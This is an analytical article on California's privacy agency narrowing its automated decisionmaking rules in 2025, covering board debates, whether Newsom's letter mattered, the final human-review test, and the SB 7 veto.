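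The fall in ADMT costs is easier to understand. LAist reports that the first-year estimate dropped from $834 million to $143 million because about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The agency estimated that 5,233 businesses would still be covered, based on its own knowledge of how companies use ADMT. Removing behavioral advertising probably explains only a small part of the saving. In 2024 the agency estimated that a milder alternative, which Form 399 describes as dropping the advertising trigger, would lower ADMT costs by only about a fifth. Most of the rest probably came from the new definition of ADMT, which excludes software when a human reviewer has real authority over the decision.

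## How did the rules change, and did the letter change them?

The board made most of the cuts on April 4, nineteen days before Newsom's letter. Staff proposed more cuts in a draft they posted on April 30, a week after the letter. The final rules closely follow the version that then went out for comment.

| Subject | November 2024 draft | Board's directions, April 4 | May 2025 draft | Final rules |
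| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of ADMT | Software that executes, replaces or "substantially facilitates" a human decision | Only software that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | As directed | Same as May |
| Significant decisions | Work, lending, housing, education, healthcare, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods | Drop the last three; look again at the allocation of work | Last three gone; allocation of work still in | Same as May |
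| Behavioral advertising | ADMT duties and risk assessment | Remove | Removed | Same as May |
| Profiling at work, in education and in public | ADMT duties and risk assessment | Not removed | Risk assessment only, and in public only at sensitive locations | Same as May |
| AI training | ADMT duties and risk assessment if the system could serve a listed use | Narrow to uses the business knows about | Narrower risk assessment only | Same as May |
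| The term "artificial intelligence" | Used in the risk assessment rules | Remove | Removed | Absent |

The last column is repetitive for a procedural reason. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, told the board on May 1 that any further substantive change would need another round of public comment. The board adopted the rules in July without another comment round.

### What the board decided on April 4

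Four of the five board members attended the April 4 meeting. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, staff brought them six questions drawn from the public comments and three possible definitions of ADMT. The broadest, like a definition already in California's Government Code, would have covered software that merely assists a human decision. The narrowest, which business groups wanted, covered only decisions made solely by software.

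The members chose the middle option, under which software falls outside the rules if a qualified person is really involved in the decision. Jennifer Urban, the chair, objected to the word "solely" because she had read about a health insurer whose doctor had signed off 60,000 claims decisions in a month by checking a box. On paper, a human had taken part in each decision. Alastair Mactaggart said he had left "solely" out of Proposition 24 to avoid that loophole, but now wished he had included it.

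The board also dropped insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions. It removed the words "access to", which Mactaggart thought could turn ordinary advertising into a significant decision. He asked whether a company that showed a hospital's advertisement to one person and not another had denied the second person an opportunity. Urban thought he was misreading the draft, but the board told staff to state plainly that advertising did not count.

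The allocation of work was harder to settle. Mactaggart cited a company that had made 660 million work assignments in California in a year and said these could not all be significant decisions. Drew Liebert and Jeffrey Worthe wanted more information before deciding, and Worthe expected labor groups to have views. Staff agreed to consider treating employees and gig workers differently.

Worthe pushed hardest to remove the term "artificial intelligence", which he believed appeared 17 times. He argued that the average voter knew almost nothing about AI in November 2020 and so couldn't have meant the agency to regulate it. The board agreed to drop the term, but doing so did not exempt software that uses AI.

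### What staff cut by May 1

The May draft went further. In the CPPA's transcript of the May 1 meeting, staff explain that they removed profiling and training as triggers for the ADMT duties, leaving only significant decisions. They also gave businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply, a delay the law did not require. Staff attribute these changes to the board's wish in April to cut costs and start small, and tell members more than once that they can restore what was removed.

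Urban asked staff to confirm that at most about 10% of the businesses covered by the CCPA would have ADMT duties, then said the figure was a surprise but not necessarily a bad one. Later she said more directly that the draft went "further than the Board's guidance in early April" in favoring businesses, and that staff had "really cut to the bone". She recalled that in April the board had discussed limiting the triggers with a test of what a business knew, but had not "cut those thresholds back completely".

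Liebert shared some of Urban's unease and said he hoped the board hadn't gone too far. Worthe was comfortable with 10% because he would rather start with too few businesses and add more later. Mactaggart thought the rules were in much better shape but still wanted changes. All five members voted to open the draft for comment until June 2.

One later edit came from an objection by Mactaggart. The May 1 draft required a risk assessment for profiling people based on their presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic, and he said this might cover a company delivering pizza to nurses at a hospital. Staff doubted that it would but agreed to tighten the wording, and the final rules exempt businesses that use the information only to deliver goods or provide a ride.

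### Did the letter make a difference?

The letter can't have caused the new definition of ADMT, the shorter list of decisions, or the removal of behavioral advertising and the term "artificial intelligence", because the board had settled all of these by April 4, before Newsom wrote. The only changes it could have influenced are the 2027 start date and the cuts to profiling and training, which first appeared in public a week after the letter.

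The letter could have prompted the deletion of the two triggers, since a week is long enough to make those cuts to a draft. But nobody at the May 1 meeting said that it had, and no board member mentioned the letter during the debate on the rules. This is only weak evidence that the letter had no effect, because members are not allowed to take instructions from the governor and would have had little reason to draw attention to his influence.

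Business groups were more open about citing Newsom's comments. Six of their seven speakers that day did so, several in nearly identical words. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber called the letter "the governor's directive", which overstated its force. Some speakers also asked the board to take AI out of the rules. Urban interrupted to explain that the board had already done so, but a later speaker repeated the request.

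The letter might have discouraged the board from restoring what staff had cut, but the cuts would probably have survived without it. Urban and Liebert, the two members who worried aloud about cutting too much, would have needed a third vote to reverse them. Worthe and Mactaggart plainly wouldn't have supplied it. Brandie Nonnecke might have, but her questions were mostly about how to make risk assessments meaningful, and she did not ask for the old triggers back.

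Newsom's office may have had more influence before the letter. He wrote that it had been relaying concerns to staff for a year, and those conversations were private. On April 4, Mactaggart pointed to the recent report of the governor's AI task force, in which Nonnecke had taken part, and to dozens of AI bills in the Legislature. Urban mentioned the governor's executive order on AI and said it was safe to say that no member wanted to conflict with the state's broader work. Members were therefore aware of both the governor's and the Legislature's work on AI before the letter. Liebert later said that removing AI from the text left the subject "appropriately to the legislature".

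The best-documented explanation for the changes is pressure from industry, through public comments about costs and the risk of lawsuits. Staff drew the options they presented on April 4 from those comments. Worthe persuaded Mactaggart to put off his proposed pause and go through the options first, arguing that a smaller set of rules would leave less legal risk to analyze. Worthe was also worried about jobs, and said several times that it was easier to expand the rules later than to cut them back. Daylami said CalChamber had raised much the same concerns at every board meeting since September 2023, and that April was the first time it felt heard.

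Worthe complicates this a little, because he was almost certainly one of Newsom's two appointees. But the other was Urban, who resisted some of the same cuts, and Worthe gave his own reasons in public. From the record, I think the letter supported a retreat already under way and changed little or nothing in the text of the rules. The earlier private contacts could have mattered more, but there is no good way to tell from the public meetings.

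### What the final rules require

The final rules turn on human involvement. Software is not ADMT if the person making the decision meets all three parts of a test:

- They know how to interpret and use the software's output.
- They review and analyze that output, along with any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If any part is missing and the decision is a significant one, the business has to give notice before using the software, offer an opt-out and explain the result on request. It can put the notice inside the general privacy notice it already gives when collecting information. Urban accepted this but worried that companies would bury the notice in text nobody reads. The business has to explain in the notice what happens instead if a person opts out, but it doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

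The opt-out keeps its exceptions for human appeals and for software used only to assess applicants or to allocate work and pay. The reviewer who hears an appeal must now meet standards that mirror the three-part test. The software exception still applies only if the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Mactaggart disliked the last condition. He asked how a small business could verify off-the-shelf software, and whether a ride-hailing company would have to collect its drivers' race and sexual orientation to prove that it treated them equally. Urban replied that small businesses aren't allowed to discriminate either. Laird added that the condition applied only to businesses that chose to use the exception. Mactaggart's concern about data was valid, though, because it is hard to test software for racial bias without knowing or estimating people's race.

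The requirements for risk assessments also became less demanding. Businesses now send the agency a yearly summary instead of an abridged version of each assessment. The summary includes the number of assessments and the types of personal information involved, and an executive has to attest that it is accurate. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for a full report, the business has 30 days to provide it, up from 10 business days in the first draft.

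### A manager and a list of ten

Suppose a company uses software to rank 500 job applicants, and a manager hires one of the top ten.

Under the November 2024 draft, the software was ADMT because its ranking was a key factor in the decision, however carefully the manager worked. The company would have had to conduct a risk assessment and give all 500 applicants a notice and, if they asked, an explanation. It could have refused opt-outs by showing that the software worked as intended and did not discriminate.

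Under the final rules, a manager who approves the software's first choice without reading anything fails the second part of the test. The software therefore counts as ADMT, and the company has much the same duties as before, with the same exception to the opt-out requirement.

A manager who understands the ranking, reads the ten files and is free to reject the software's favorite passes the test, at least for those ten people. The company then owes them no ADMT notice or explanation, and doesn't need a risk assessment on this ground. (It might still need one if the software analyzed, say, video of the applicants.)

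The other 490 are a harder case. The manager never looked at their files, so on a plain reading the software rejected them without human involvement and the duties apply. The company might answer that the only decision was whom to hire, and that a qualified person made it. I think the first reading is better, because otherwise a company could avoid the rules by letting software reject nearly everyone and having a person review the few who remain.

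The company is also the first to judge whether the rules apply. If it decides its manager passes the test, it sends no notice, and a rejected applicant may never learn there was anything to question.

### Adoption and complaints from both sides

The board adopted the rules unanimously on July 24, 2025. At that meeting, executive director Tom Kemp said that California would "set the gold standard" even after the recent changes (meeting transcript, California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, though the ADMT duties start later.

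CalChamber and consumer advocates both disliked the result, for opposite reasons they had given on May 1. CalChamber still wanted the narrowest definition, covering only decisions made with no human involvement. Swati Chintala of TechEquity, an advocacy group, said employers could "self-certify" their way out of the rules by claiming that software did not substantially replace a human.

Chintala also said that the new definition didn't require meaningful human review, which was too strong, since the three-part test does require it. Brynne O'Neal of the California Nurses Association made a better version of the complaint, saying that workers often follow software's recommendations for fear of retaliation. Under the test, a nurse who can't safely overrule the software arguably lacks the authority to change its decision, so the rules should apply, but that would be difficult to prove from outside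 the hospital.

Staff modeled the test on Colorado's privacy rules and European guidance. Colorado's test is whether a human gave "meaningful consideration" to the available data and had authority "to change or influence the outcome". Staff said California's administrative law required a more exact test. California's version is stricter in one respect, because it requires authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who can only recommend a candidate may influence the outcome, which could be enough in Colorado but not in California.

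### Newsom's veto of SB 7

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work. In his veto message he gave the agency's new rules as one reason, writing that they partially addressed the bill's aims and that the state should see how well they worked before passing another law.

The rules were a limited substitute for SB 7, which covered software that assists a human decision. The board had declined to cover such software in April, when Laird told members that the narrower definition would leave the Legislature room to fill the gaps. The Legislature tried to fill one, and Newsom pointed to the narrower rules as a reason to wait. The wait would be long, because businesses have no ADMT duties under those rules until January 1, 2027.
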